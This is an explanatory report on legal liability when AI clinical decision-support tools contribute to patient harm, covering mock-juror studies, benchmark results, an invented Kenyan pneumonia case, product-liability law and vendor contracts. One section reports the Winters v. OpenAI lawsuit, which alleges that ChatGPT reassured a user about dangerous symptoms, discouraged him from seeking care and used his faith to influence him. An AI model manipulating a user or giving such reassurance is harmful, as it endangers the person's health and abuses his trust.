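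In November 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that mock jurors sided more often with the patient when AI had contradicted the radiologist. The finding comes from a study that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published in NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 people judged two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. The team randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had AI, whether the AI found the problem, and whether jurors heard about its error rate.

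Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for the brain bleed:

| What jurors heard | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors heard how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

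In the lung cancer case, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Telling jurors about false alarms also made them more lenient towards a radiologist who had rejected a correct finding. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right until they hear otherwise.

The headline is broader than the experiment, because in every version the radiologist had missed a real abnormality. Jurors never judged someone who was right to disagree with AI, though such a person would rarely face a lawsuit. The results also suggest that a clinician's lawyer should tell the court how often the tool gives false alarms and false reassurance. According to Bettelheim, Bernstein's group has since found that double-checking the AI's results could also reduce the risk of losing a case.

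None of these participants sat through a trial, heard opposing experts or discussed the case with other jurors. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which facts change people's minds than of how often a clinician would lose in court.

### Whether a strong study can make refusal negligent

As AI becomes more accurate, it becomes harder to defend a clinician who ignores it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. A Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives the results for 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 22% for generalist physicians working from memory and 36% for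 those with reference materials. On US emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

Differences this large make it implausible that most generalists would do better than the system on cases like these. Critics object that specialists, who were not part of the comparison, would normally handle such cases. That is a fair point about a Boston hospital, but a clinical officer has less training than the generalists in the study and often has no specialist to call, so the gap between her and the system would probably be wider.

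The study still lacks much of the evidence a negligence claim would need. As with other simulated cases, the facts are already on file, whereas a rural clinic may have no laboratory to supply them. All the journal's patients had a diagnosis worth publishing, so their cases show little about how often the system would raise false alarms among children with colds. The simulation also did not establish what happens to patients, as EconoTimes points out in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which could provide some of that evidence.

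A court would also need evidence about the tool the officer had. It could infer little from MAI-DxO's score about a different product running on an older model with different instructions.

Professional opinion has not shifted towards deferring to AI either. In *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026), the American Medical Association and five specialist societies object to casting AI as smarter than physicians. Under Bolam, opinion of this kind helps a clinician who relied on her own judgement. Under Bolitho, however, a judge can reject professional opinion that ignores strong evidence. If trials showed that a particular tool saved children's lives in clinics like hers, the fact that most of her colleagues ignore it would be a poor defence.

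The change will probably come in stages. Results from simulated cases can already make it unreasonable to dismiss a serious warning without examining the patient again, but they cannot show that an officer was negligent if they did so, found good reasons to disagree and acted on them. Berz knew of an earlier result of up to 85% for MAI-DxO and still concluded that doctors have no general duty to follow AI.

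### Councils, employers and prosecutors

The family may never sue, and the officer could still lose her job, her registration or her liberty. In Kenya she might have to answer in four places:

| Forum | What it decides | Most serious result for her |
|---|---|---|
| Civil court | Whether her negligence caused the death | An order to pay damages |
| Clinical Officers Council | Whether she may continue to practise | Removal from the register |
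| County, as her employer | Whether she did her work properly | Dismissal |
| Criminal court | Whether she committed an offence | Prison |

The council registers and disciplines clinical officers under an Act of 2017. It judges a clinical officer's conduct, so it can still pursue a case against her if the child would have died anyway, whereas a negligence claim would fail. She could face discipline if a log showed that she closed hundreds of red alerts within two seconds each, even if no patient was harmed.

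The county is in an awkward position, because it chose the tool and decided how many patients the clinician would see. Kenya's Employment Act requires an employer to explain its reasons and hear the employee before dismissing her for misconduct or poor performance. At the hearing, she can bring up the queue, the missing equipment and the false alarms, and she should be able to see the software's log beforehand.

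Criminal charges must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than for civil claims. Kenya's Penal Code treats causing death through "culpable negligence" as manslaughter, and has a lesser offence for medical treatment so rash or negligent that it endangers life. England requires gross negligence for manslaughter. In South Africa, ordinary negligence can be enough for culpable homicide, so clinicians there are more exposed to criminal liability.

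The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician in England, shows how these forums can disagree. A six-year-old boy in her care died of sepsis in 2011. She was covering for absent colleagues that day, and a computer failure delayed his blood results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, although the computer failure was part of her defence. A professional tribunal suspended her for a year, the High Court then struck her off at the regulator's request, and the Court of Appeal restored the suspension in 2018.

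### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the person takes the damage, and this protects the technology's reputation.

*How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* (Brand, 2026), which advises doctors, opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg. A self-driving Uber car killed her in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The company, its engineers and the officials who allowed the tests all had some part in her death. The safety driver in the car pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had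 been looking at her phone. Elish is concerned that the person nearest the accident bears too much of the blame. This can happen even when that person did make a mistake.

A clinic can create the same situation through ordinary management. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that buys an accurate, fast tool and tells its physicians only to check the output. Because checking takes less time, the clinic then gives each of them more patients. Most physicians would soon accept whatever the tool suggested. They would remain legally responsible for decisions they no longer had time to make, which would make them what Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge".

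Experiments suggest that people do shift blame in this way. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US participants to judge two accidents each, from a set that included a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. After learning that an AI cannot bear legal fault, they divided it again among the other three.

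About 36% had given the AI some of the blame. In 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on how it is calculated, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim, not only to the company. The range is very wide and none of the accidents was medical. But in a clinic the user is the officer, and those on the victim's side include a mother who may be accused of coming too late. Bettelheim also describes research by a Johns Hopkins team, which found that people consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

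One reply is that somebody has to feel responsible for the patient. The officer is the only person in the chain who sees the child, and she may look less carefully if she expects the vendor to answer for mistakes. Liu and Wu offer some support for this. Physicians who heard that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were worse at judging their own accuracy. The gap between their confidence and accuracy averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 in the control group.

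Physicians told that they bore full responsibility did no better than the control group on this measure either, with a gap of 0.19. Those who received reminders at the moment they disagreed with the AI had the smallest gap, 0.04. The experiment was small, and no participant treated a real patient or faced a lawsuit. It supports keeping clinicians responsible, but gives no reason to think that blaming them more would make them more careful.

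Negligence law can accommodate both concerns if judges take the words "in the circumstances" seriously. The officer should be judged by what a competent colleague could have done with the same patient, queue and screen, and not blamed for a fault that no such colleague could have noticed. But the court may see a complete record of what she typed and nothing about the 39 other patients she saw that day.

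### The officer in variants A, B and C

The answers below assume that the officer gave the child no antibiotic and that better care would probably have saved the child. If the second assumption is wrong, the negligence claim fails in every variant, though the council could still act.

In **Variant A**, the officer recorded no breathing rate and the tool gave a green response. She probably breached her duty. Counting breaths is a basic step for a small child with a cough, and the tool cannot do it for her. A green response to notes without that count gave her no good reason to skip it. Her best defence, under Bolam, is that competent officers in clinics this busy often leave it out. Under Bolitho, a judge could reject that practice as illogical, because the check takes one minute and the disease kills children. Causation is the weak point in the family's case, because nobody knows what the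 count would have shown.

In **Variant B**, the clinician recorded 52 breaths a minute and the tool gave a green response. She had a guideline identifying that rate as a warning sign, so a court would probably find a breach here too. The tool's mistake helps to explain hers but does not excuse it, because relying on software is hardest to defend when the patient's signs contradict it. Bernstein's mock jurors were no harsher on a radiologist when the AI had made the same error, and were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. The council could reasonably treat the green check mark as a reason to retrain rather than suspend her.

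**Variant C: 52 breaths a minute, red alert.** The clinician is hardest to defend in this case. She had the sign, the guideline and a correct warning, but the log shows she closed the warning after two seconds. Most people would blame her, as they blamed the radiologist who missed what the AI had found.

Even so, the two seconds should not decide the matter alone. If the tool had shown her 30 red alerts that day and most were trivial, a competent officer might also have stopped reading them. If she had already checked the child's oxygen, found no danger signs and prescribed an antibiotic, WHO's guidance would support treatment at home, and her decision not to refer could be reasonable despite the outcome. According to the log, she did none of this, and a finding of negligence is likely. A manslaughter conviction would require much more, such as evidence that she knew how ill the child was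 and did nothing.

### What to write down

Clinicians will find it hard to prove that they had good reasons for a decision if they recorded only the decision. English courts sometimes draw conclusions against a party who failed to keep evidence. Berz describes a case in which an employer had not carried out compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the suing worker's evidence more favourably. In another case, a missing call log did not count against the defendant because nobody had a duty to keep it. Clinicians do have a duty to keep notes, so a court could count missing notes against them.

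One of the ten physicians interviewed in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that recording whether they had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation could affect their liability. But leaving that decision out of the notes offers little protection with a tool like AI Consult, because the software logs the alert anyway. Without the clinician's explanation, a court would see only that she dismissed it.

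The officer should record:

- what she measured and observed, including normal findings, and anything she could not measure and why
- her own diagnosis, before she sees the tool's advice if the system allows it
- whether she followed all, some or none of the advice
- a reason that refers to this patient, since "clinical judgement" explains nothing
- any referral, and whether the family was able to go
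- what she told the parent about danger signs and when to come back
- anyone she tried to consult, and whether they answered

The clinician should mark later additions to the record as late and give the time. Brand also advises South African doctors to tell patients when they use AI and to record the patient's consent. In a busy clinic, staff could do both at registration.

When the officer rejects a red alert, a line or two from her is enough, because the tool's log already records its advice. Writing a full account of every visit would take time away from patients. In variant C, a defensible note might have read: "Breaths 52, oxygen 96%, drinking well, no danger signs. Not referred. Amoxicillin given, mother to return at once if child worse or not drinking." If that takes half a minute to write and she rejects three red alerts a day, she spends 90 seconds a day on these notes.

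## Deciding whether the vendor or model developer is at fault

A family that wins its case against a clinical officer may find that she cannot pay. The companies that built and sold the tool may have more money or better insurance, and they had more control over what it showed her. But product liability law developed around physical goods such as cars and kettles, so the family may first have to argue that the tool is a product.

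### Routes to a company

One option for the family is to claim that the tool was a defective product. They have to prove the defect and show that it caused the death, but in many countries they don't have to prove that the company was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability.

Another is failure to warn, which applies when a company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users about it. A warning that the tool often misses pneumonia when the breathing rate is left blank would give an officer a reason to count the patient's breaths, while "AI can make mistakes" gives her little to act on. In some countries, the maker of a medical product can meet this duty by warning the clinician instead of the patient.

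Breach of contract is mainly a claim for the county, which can sue if the tool fell short of what the vendor promised. Kenya's Sale of Goods Act adds implied terms on quality and fitness for purpose. TripleOKLaw's *Warranty Rights in Kenya* (2026) discusses these terms and the legal limits on exclusion clauses. The family has no contract with the vendor and normally cannot sue under the county's contract, but the county could use that contract to recover money it has had to pay the family.

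The family can also sue a company for ordinary negligence, for example if it released an update without testing it. The family would have to prove carelessness, and the company will hold most of the evidence.

### Why software has been hard to fit in

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, including AI. Some of the 51 were not about health care. The medical cases fell into three groups: software for managing care, software that clinicians consulted before making a decision, and software inside devices such as infusion pumps.

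Courts were reluctant to apply product liability to something intangible. In one non-medical case, a court dismissed design-defect claims partly because it did not consider an algorithm a product. Families who got past this obstacle often still failed, because they had to identify the design flaw that caused the software's error, not just show that an error had occurred, and most US states also require proof that a reasonable, safer design was available. Both are hard to prove for a model whose engineers may be unable to explain a particular answer.

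Regulatory approval can make a claim even harder. Some devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are protected from injury claims in state courts.

Some claims did get further. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court allowed a claim that a confusing screen had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. A confusing screen is easier to explain to a judge than a faulty model, and an alert that officers can close without reading may be too.

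The review dates from early 2024, and US courts have since become somewhat more open to these claims. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that in May 2025 a Florida court rejected a free-speech defence in a case about a chatbot and a boy's death.

### The new European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles several of these questions. It covers products placed on the EU market or first used there after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

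Software is a product, whether it is installed on a clinic's computer or runs on a server abroad, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. A tool like AI Consult would therefore be covered if a company supplied it commercially in Europe.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, a court must consider any failure to do so. The directive's example is a smoke alarm. Korom and colleagues classed missing warnings at Penda as failures to prevent harm, not harm the AI tool had caused, but under the directive such a failure can itself be evidence of a defect.

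**Disclosure of evidence.** A family with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that non-specialists can understand. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Once a defect is established, the court presumes it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

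The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the invented case, it could use the hospital's drug stock record to argue that the child would have died even after a correct warning.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It cannot do so if the defect came from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A better version does not on its own prove that the old one was defective, so the much higher test scores of GPT-4o's successors would not be enough to win a case about GPT-4o.

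Two further rules would help a family whose child had seen a careless clinician. The clinician's mistake does not reduce what the company owes the family, and no contract can exclude or limit the company's liability to them.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring it back. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while a leading centre-right member thinks the AI Act is enough. The AI Act sets safety duties and penalties but does not give a bereaved family a right to compensation.

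### Whether a family in Nairobi or Kano could use them

A patient's family almost certainly cannot use the EU Product Liability Directive to hold a vendor liable if it sells only in Kenya or Nigeria. The directive protects "any natural person", so the family's nationality is no obstacle. But a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the EU market or put it into service there, which such a vendor can easily do.

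A family would have a better argument if the same tool was also sold in Europe, but the family would still need a European court with authority over the company. Under EU rules on cross-border claims, that court would usually apply the law of the country where the victim lived, provided the product was sold there, so a judge in Paris could end up applying Kenyan law to the death of a patient who lived in Kenya.

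The directive may help indirectly. EU countries must publish final appeal judgments in these cases, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. If a European court found that a particular version of a tool missed fast breathing in children, a lawyer in Nairobi could use that finding to decide what to test and which documents to demand.

### South Africa, Kenya and India

Families in Africa and India will usually depend on national law. These are the provisions most likely to matter:

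| Law | Section | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, Consumer Protection Act 2008 | 61(1) | Producers, importers, distributors and retailers pay for harm from unsafe or defective goods or inadequate warnings, even if they were not negligent |
| | 5(5) | Section 61 still applies when the State is the buyer |
| Kenya, Competition Act 2010 | 64 | A manufacturer that supplies defective goods must compensate an injured individual |
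| | 65 | A supplier that does not respond to a written request to identify the manufacturer or its own supplier can be treated as the manufacturer after 30 days |
| | 6 | The Act reaches people abroad who supply goods or services into Kenya |
| India, Consumer Protection Act 2019 | 84 | A manufacturer is liable for defects in manufacture or design and for inadequate instructions or warnings |
| | 86(d) | The seller is liable if the manufacturer is unknown or beyond the reach of Indian law |

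South Africa's law is the clearest about software. Its definition of goods, in the original text of the *Consumer Protection Act, 2008* (2008) from LawLibrary, includes software, code and licences to use them. When several parties are liable for the same harm, section 61, in Acts Online's *Consumer Protection Act, 2008* (2008), makes them jointly responsible, so the family can claim the full amount from whichever company can pay. The family has three years from the death to bring the claim.

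In South Africa, a foreign model developer is difficult to hold liable. A "producer" makes the goods in South Africa or uses branding that suggests it does. An "importer" brings goods into the country, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so if a model stays on a server in the United States and only its answers cross the border. A South African vendor that built the tool around that model is easier to hold liable. It cannot limit its liability under section 61, but Michalsons, a South African law firm, notes that a supplier can recover what it paid from whoever was at fault.

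In Kenya, the rules on defective products are in a statute mainly about competition between businesses, Kenya Law's *Competition Act* (2010). Its definition of goods lists ships, animals, crops, gas, water and electricity, but not software. The list is not exhaustive, and the family could argue that software is no less tangible than electricity. A vendor could reply that a tool used over the internet is a service, which section 64 does not cover. The whole claim could depend on whether the court treats the tool as a good or a service.

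Section 63, on goods unfit for their purpose, is less useful. It applies when a manufacturer sells to someone who resells to a consumer, but the county bought the tool to use in its own clinic. Section 66 also gives a manufacturer several defences, including that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

India's product liability rules took effect on 20 July 2020, according to Bar and Bench's *Product Liability under the Consumer Protection Act, 2019*. Section 86(d), in Vidhi Judicial's *The Consumer Protection Act, 2019* (2019), lets the family claim against the local seller when a foreign manufacturer is absent. Kenya and South Africa could usefully copy this provision for medical software.

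But in the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the Act defines a product as an article or substance in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", which does not obviously include software. A dead consumer's heirs may bring a claim, but the Act ties consumer status to payment and does not cover free services. That could exclude a patient at a free government clinic, although the family might argue that the patient benefited from a tool the government had paid for.

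### The label "decision support only"

Vendors often describe their tools as supporting a clinician's decision, which can affect whether a regulator checks them. Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so an LLM that comments on notes might avoid a review that software for reading chest X-rays has to pass.

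Few mandatory safety rules may apply to a tool that falls outside device regulation, so a family loses one of the simpler ways to prove a defect, which is to show that the tool broke such a rule. Kenya's device regulator put AI Consult outside its scope, so a family there would be in much the same position.

The label can also move blame to the clinician. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, heart-screening software classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licence gave physicians the final decision. The claim that the physicians should have questioned the result could go to trial.

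That result is fair if the clinician had a realistic chance to catch the error. It is harder to defend where a clinic uses the tool because it has no doctor, and where staff let through more than half of the tool's harmful advice, as they did in the first review at Penda. A vendor that knows this can hardly claim that it did not foresee officers relying on its tool. Similarly, under the EU directive, warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes that users make through lack of concentration.

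Advertising can also undermine the disclaimer on a tool's label. If a vendor's brochure for a health ministry includes the claim that the tool will make up for a shortage of doctors, the family's lawyer should show the judge both the brochure and the disclaimer.

Having a person check the AI's output may make a lawsuit against the clinic more likely. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello suggests that tools with a person in the loop may create more liability for hospitals and clinicians, because a lawyer can connect the error to how that person used the tool.

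### What contracts do with the risk

Vendors often license the tool "as is", without promising that its output is accurate. The licence may also leave all clinical decisions to the user and cap the vendor's liability. It may contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Either party can be the one making that promise, so a county that signs the licence without reading it may be promising to pay the vendor's legal costs.

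Liability caps can be very low. One common formula sets the cap at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The model behind AI Consult cost four US cents per patient to run. At that price, a clinic with 12,000 visits a year would pay $480 in model fees, and the formula would cap the developer's liability for a death at $480. The cap would apply to whoever tried to pass the cost of the family's claim on to the developer, but not normally to the family, who never signed the contract.

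Mello and Guha recommend that the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for poor deployment or misuse. They also suggest setting minimum insurance requirements and requiring the developer to share its validation methods and its assumptions about the data the tool receives. They think US hospitals can bargain for these terms because AI companies compete with each other. A single Kenyan county using a donor's money has less bargaining power, so it would do better to negotiate jointly with other counties or have the donor make the terms a condition of its grant.

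### Separating the vendor from the model developer

In the invented case, the vendor wrote the instructions, set the threshold for an alert and designed the screen. The developer made a general model that many customers use for other purposes. If the vendor never asked the model to look for fast breathing, blaming the developer makes little sense.

The law often gives component makers a defence along these lines. In Kenya, a component maker can escape liability under section 66 if the defect is due only to the design of the finished goods or to instructions or warnings from the finished goods' manufacturer. The EU directive has a similar rule but also lets the family claim the full amount from either company if both were responsible. India's section 87 protects a component maker from a failure-to-warn claim if it gave the necessary warnings to the company that bought the component.

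An investigator can get some evidence by running the child's notes through the model with and without the vendor's instructions. If the model flags the fast breathing when simply asked to look for danger signs, but misses it under the vendor's instructions, the fault is probably in the instructions. If it misses the sign both times, the model itself looks weak. Even then, the developer can argue that it never promised the model would detect pneumonia and that the vendor should have tested whether it could. This argument is weaker if the developer promoted the model for clinical use or helped to build the tool, as OpenAI did by giving Penda technical guidance.

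A developer can also cite its terms of use in its defence. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025, for example, barred tailored medical advice without the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional. A Kenyan clinical officer is licensed, but a community health worker using the same tool alone may not be. In that case, the developer could argue that the vendor broke the terms. This defence is good against the vendor, but weaker against a patient's family if the developer knew about the use and kept accepting payment for it.

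### Foreign courts and empty bank accounts

To sue the developer in Kenya, the family must first persuade the court that it has authority over a foreign company. That is possible, since in 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators to pursue claims there against Meta, which had argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. But if the family won and the developer had no assets in Kenya, the family would have to ask a US court to recognise the judgment before it could collect any money.

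Suing in the United States avoids that step, but a US court can decline a case that it thinks belongs elsewhere. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of claims over Scottish passengers who had died in a crash in Scotland, even though the makers of the aircraft and propeller were American and Scottish law was less favourable to the families. A US court could easily dismiss a claim over a death in a Kenyan clinic in the same way, because the witnesses and records would be in Kenya.

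A local vendor is easier to sue, but it may be a start-up with few assets. A rule like India's section 86(d) gives the family someone to sue but doesn't ensure that the defendant can pay. Insurance may therefore be worth more to the family than a favourable rule on defects. The EU directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes, preferably not funded with public money, for cases where the liable company is insolvent.

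### Winters v. OpenAI

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in July 2026 may clarify how US law treats the design of an LLM. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, alleges that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, reassured him for months about symptoms such as dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to Quartz (2026), the complaint says the chatbot told him to rest in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. He nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs in July 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers, says the chatbot also used his faith to influence him. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*.

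His eight claims include defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorised practice of medicine. He also wants the court to order the destruction of GPT-4o or stop OpenAI from offering it. The case is now part of the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", and no court has yet decided whether his allegations are true.

AI Consult also runs on GPT-4o, so a ruling that the model's design can be a defective product would matter to anyone suing over a clinical tool. The complaint relies partly on a safety document in which OpenAI acknowledged the risk that users would depend on the model too much. A family in a clinical case could use a developer's published list of weaknesses in the same way, to show that the developer knew of a danger.

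But ChatGPT is a consumer chatbot, and Winters received its advice directly, without a vendor's instructions or a clinician in between. A clinical vendor would say that its tool's advice was meant for a trained officer who could examine the patient, and that defence cannot be tested in Winters's case. A California ruling also would not bind a Kenyan court.

### A maker that accepts liability

Digital Diagnostics, a US company, sells software that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. The company has said it accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has called for makers of autonomous clinical AI to do this.

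The company can estimate its risk because the software looks for one condition in one kind of image and can reject a poor photograph. An officer's notes given to an LLM might concern any illness and omit any detail, so an insurer would find the risk much harder to price. A vendor could still accept liability for part of what its tool does. For instance, it might guarantee a red alert whenever an officer records fast breathing in a child with a cough, because a fixed rule can trigger that alert.

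### The companies in variants A, B and C

As with the claim against the officer, what follows assumes that better care would probably have saved the child.

The family's case is strongest in Variant B, where the officer recorded 52 breaths a minute and the tool still gave a green response. If the record system failed to send the number to the model, the vendor alone is at fault. If the model received it, both companies may have to explain the response. A tool that missed the sign in 95 of 100 reruns would be hard to defend. Even two misses in 100 could point to a design defect, since a fixed rule would have caught the sign every time at almost no cost. The officer's mistake would not end the claim in South Africa, where section 61 covers harm that a defect caused "wholly or partly". In Kenya, the family would first have to show that the tool counts as goods.

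Fault is less certain in Variant A. If the vendor's instructions called for a red alert when vital signs were missing, the green response is good evidence of a defect, because the tool did not work as its maker designed it to. If they did not, the family could argue that a tool for sick children should never show a green check mark when the breathing rate is blank. The developer has a stronger defence here, because the vendor could have checked for an empty field without using a model. In either case, the missing breath count makes it hard to prove that an alert would have saved the child.

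In variant C, the tool flagged the danger and gave the right advice, so the companies are in their strongest position. The family could argue only that the alert was badly designed. If the tool showed dozens of trivial red alerts a day and let officers close them instantly, the vendor may have trained its users to ignore them. *Lowe v. Cerner* suggests that a court might consider a claim based on poor screen design. The main evidence would be the vendor's records of how quickly officers closed alerts. If those records showed that most officers read and followed the warnings, the claim would probably fail.

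### Clauses to ask for

A county can settle many of these questions in advance through its contract with the vendor. It should ask for these terms:

1. **A truthful description of use.** The contract should say that clinical officers will use the tool without a doctor present. The vendor then cannot claim later that this was misuse.
2. **The developer's written consent to that use.** Without it, the vendor may be selling a medical tool that its own supplier forbids.
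3. **Responsibility for the whole tool.** The vendor should answer for the model, the instructions, the screen and every update, and recover from the developer itself if it can. It should also agree not to argue that software falls outside the law on defective goods.
4. **An indemnity that follows the fault.** The vendor pays for wrong output, missing alerts and failed updates. The county pays if it ignores the instructions or switches off a safeguard.
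5. **No cap for death or injury.** If the vendor refuses, the cap should be at least as high as its insurance cover, not a year's fees.
6. **Insurance that covers injuries from AI errors.** Cover should continue after the contract ends, because claims can arrive years later. If it cost $30,000 a year for 50 clinics with 12,000 visits each, an invented figure, it would add five cents to each visit.
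7. **Access to the logs for the family as well as the county.** The vendor should keep them until the time limit for a claim has passed, and place a copy with a third party in case it goes out of business.
8. **Kenyan law, Kenyan courts and a local address for legal papers.** A clause that sends disputes to arbitration in California could cost the county more than the claim is worth.

Few vendors will accept all eight. A county that has to choose should put the logs and insurance first, because even a family with a strong legal claim needs evidence to prove it and a defendant that can pay.

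## Deciding whether the clinic's owner or the health ministry is at fault

A vendor may be insolvent or out of reach, but the county that ran the clinic in the invented case still exists and has a budget. The county employed the officer and bought the tool, while the national government regulated medical software and set the policy under which the county bought the tool. The law treats a government's failures as an employer differently from its failures as a regulator, so the family has to work out which kind of failure occurred before deciding what to claim.

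### Four roles of government

| Role | Holder in the invented case | Main legal route | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | County | Vicarious liability | The officer herself must have been negligent |
| Buyer and manager of the tool | County | The county's own negligence | The proof is in the county's own files |
| Regulator | National device regulator | Judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful | Usually leads to a new decision, not to payment |
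| Setter of national policy | Health ministry | A claim under the constitutional right to health | Courts hesitate to decide how to spend scarce money |

Kenya's constitution puts counties in charge of local clinics, ambulances and primary care, and leaves health policy and the national referral hospitals to the national government. The two levels of government therefore share the four roles, and each can blame the other. In a more centralised country, a health ministry may hold all four roles and so check its own purchases.

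Clinicians are also unsure how to divide responsibility. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, participants wondered whether the clinician, the hospital that approved the tool, its developer, the regulator or the wider system would answer for harm. They thought AI made responsibility harder to assign but did not remove it.

### The county as employer

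Vicarious liability is usually the family's simplest claim, because they need not show that the county itself did anything wrong. An officer who breaks a rule is normally still acting within the scope of her employment, so a county policy that officers must read every red alert would not protect the county in variant C.

This route fails if a competent officer would have made the same mistake. The county also isn't liable for the software's errors in the way it is for its staff's, because software can't be negligent. If the tool was wrong and the officer acted reasonably, the family has to either show that the county was careless in choosing or managing the tool, or sue the vendor.

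Kenyan law gives public bodies some advantages in court. The Public Authorities Limitation Act allows only 12 months for negligence claims against the government or a local authority, compared with three years for most others. A county would probably try to rely on the Act, so the family could lose its claim if it waits for an investigation that takes a year. A family that wins also cannot normally have county property seized to cover the award. It usually has to ask a court to order the responsible official to pay, which can mean a second round of litigation.

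### The county's own negligence

A health authority can be negligent even if every member of its staff did their best. In the English case *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority*, a hospital ran its maternity services on two sites about a mile apart. It could not get a senior doctor to a mother of twins in time, and the second twin suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal held the authority liable for the way it had organised the service.

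By the same reasoning, a court could examine how a county introduced an AI tool, including whether the county asked the vendor how many sick children the tool missed, tested it on local records, gave officers time to read its advice, and looked at the usage data. Lack of money is a fair defence for not having a paediatrician, but a weaker one for leaving out a fixed rule on fast breathing, which costs almost nothing.

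*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review with a US emphasis, separates a hospital's duties in buying and monitoring AI from the duties of clinicians and vendors. It finds all of these duties poorly specified. In one example, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it was unclear who should answer for 12 missed diagnoses.

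A county would be badly advised not to measure how its officers use the tool, because a judge could find that a reasonable county would have done so. But a cautious lawyer might still advise against measuring, and a county that fears a lawsuit may prefer not to know, because a log full of two-second dismissals becomes evidence against the county if a child dies. A health ministry could reduce that temptation by requiring every county to collect the same data, so that no county stands out for having measured.

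### Suing a regulator

A regulator can approve a bad tool, leave it unregulated, or ignore reports that it is dangerous. The usual remedy is judicial review, in which a judge can set aside an unlawful, unreasonable or unfair decision and order the regulator to decide again. A new decision may help other patients, but it does little for a family whose child has already died. Kenya's Fair Administrative Action Act also allows compensation in suitable cases.

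In a High Court case reported by Kenya Law, the Kenya Pharmaceutical Association challenged the country's device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, arguing that the board had acted unfairly and without public participation when it stopped issuing certain licences to pharmaceutical technologists.

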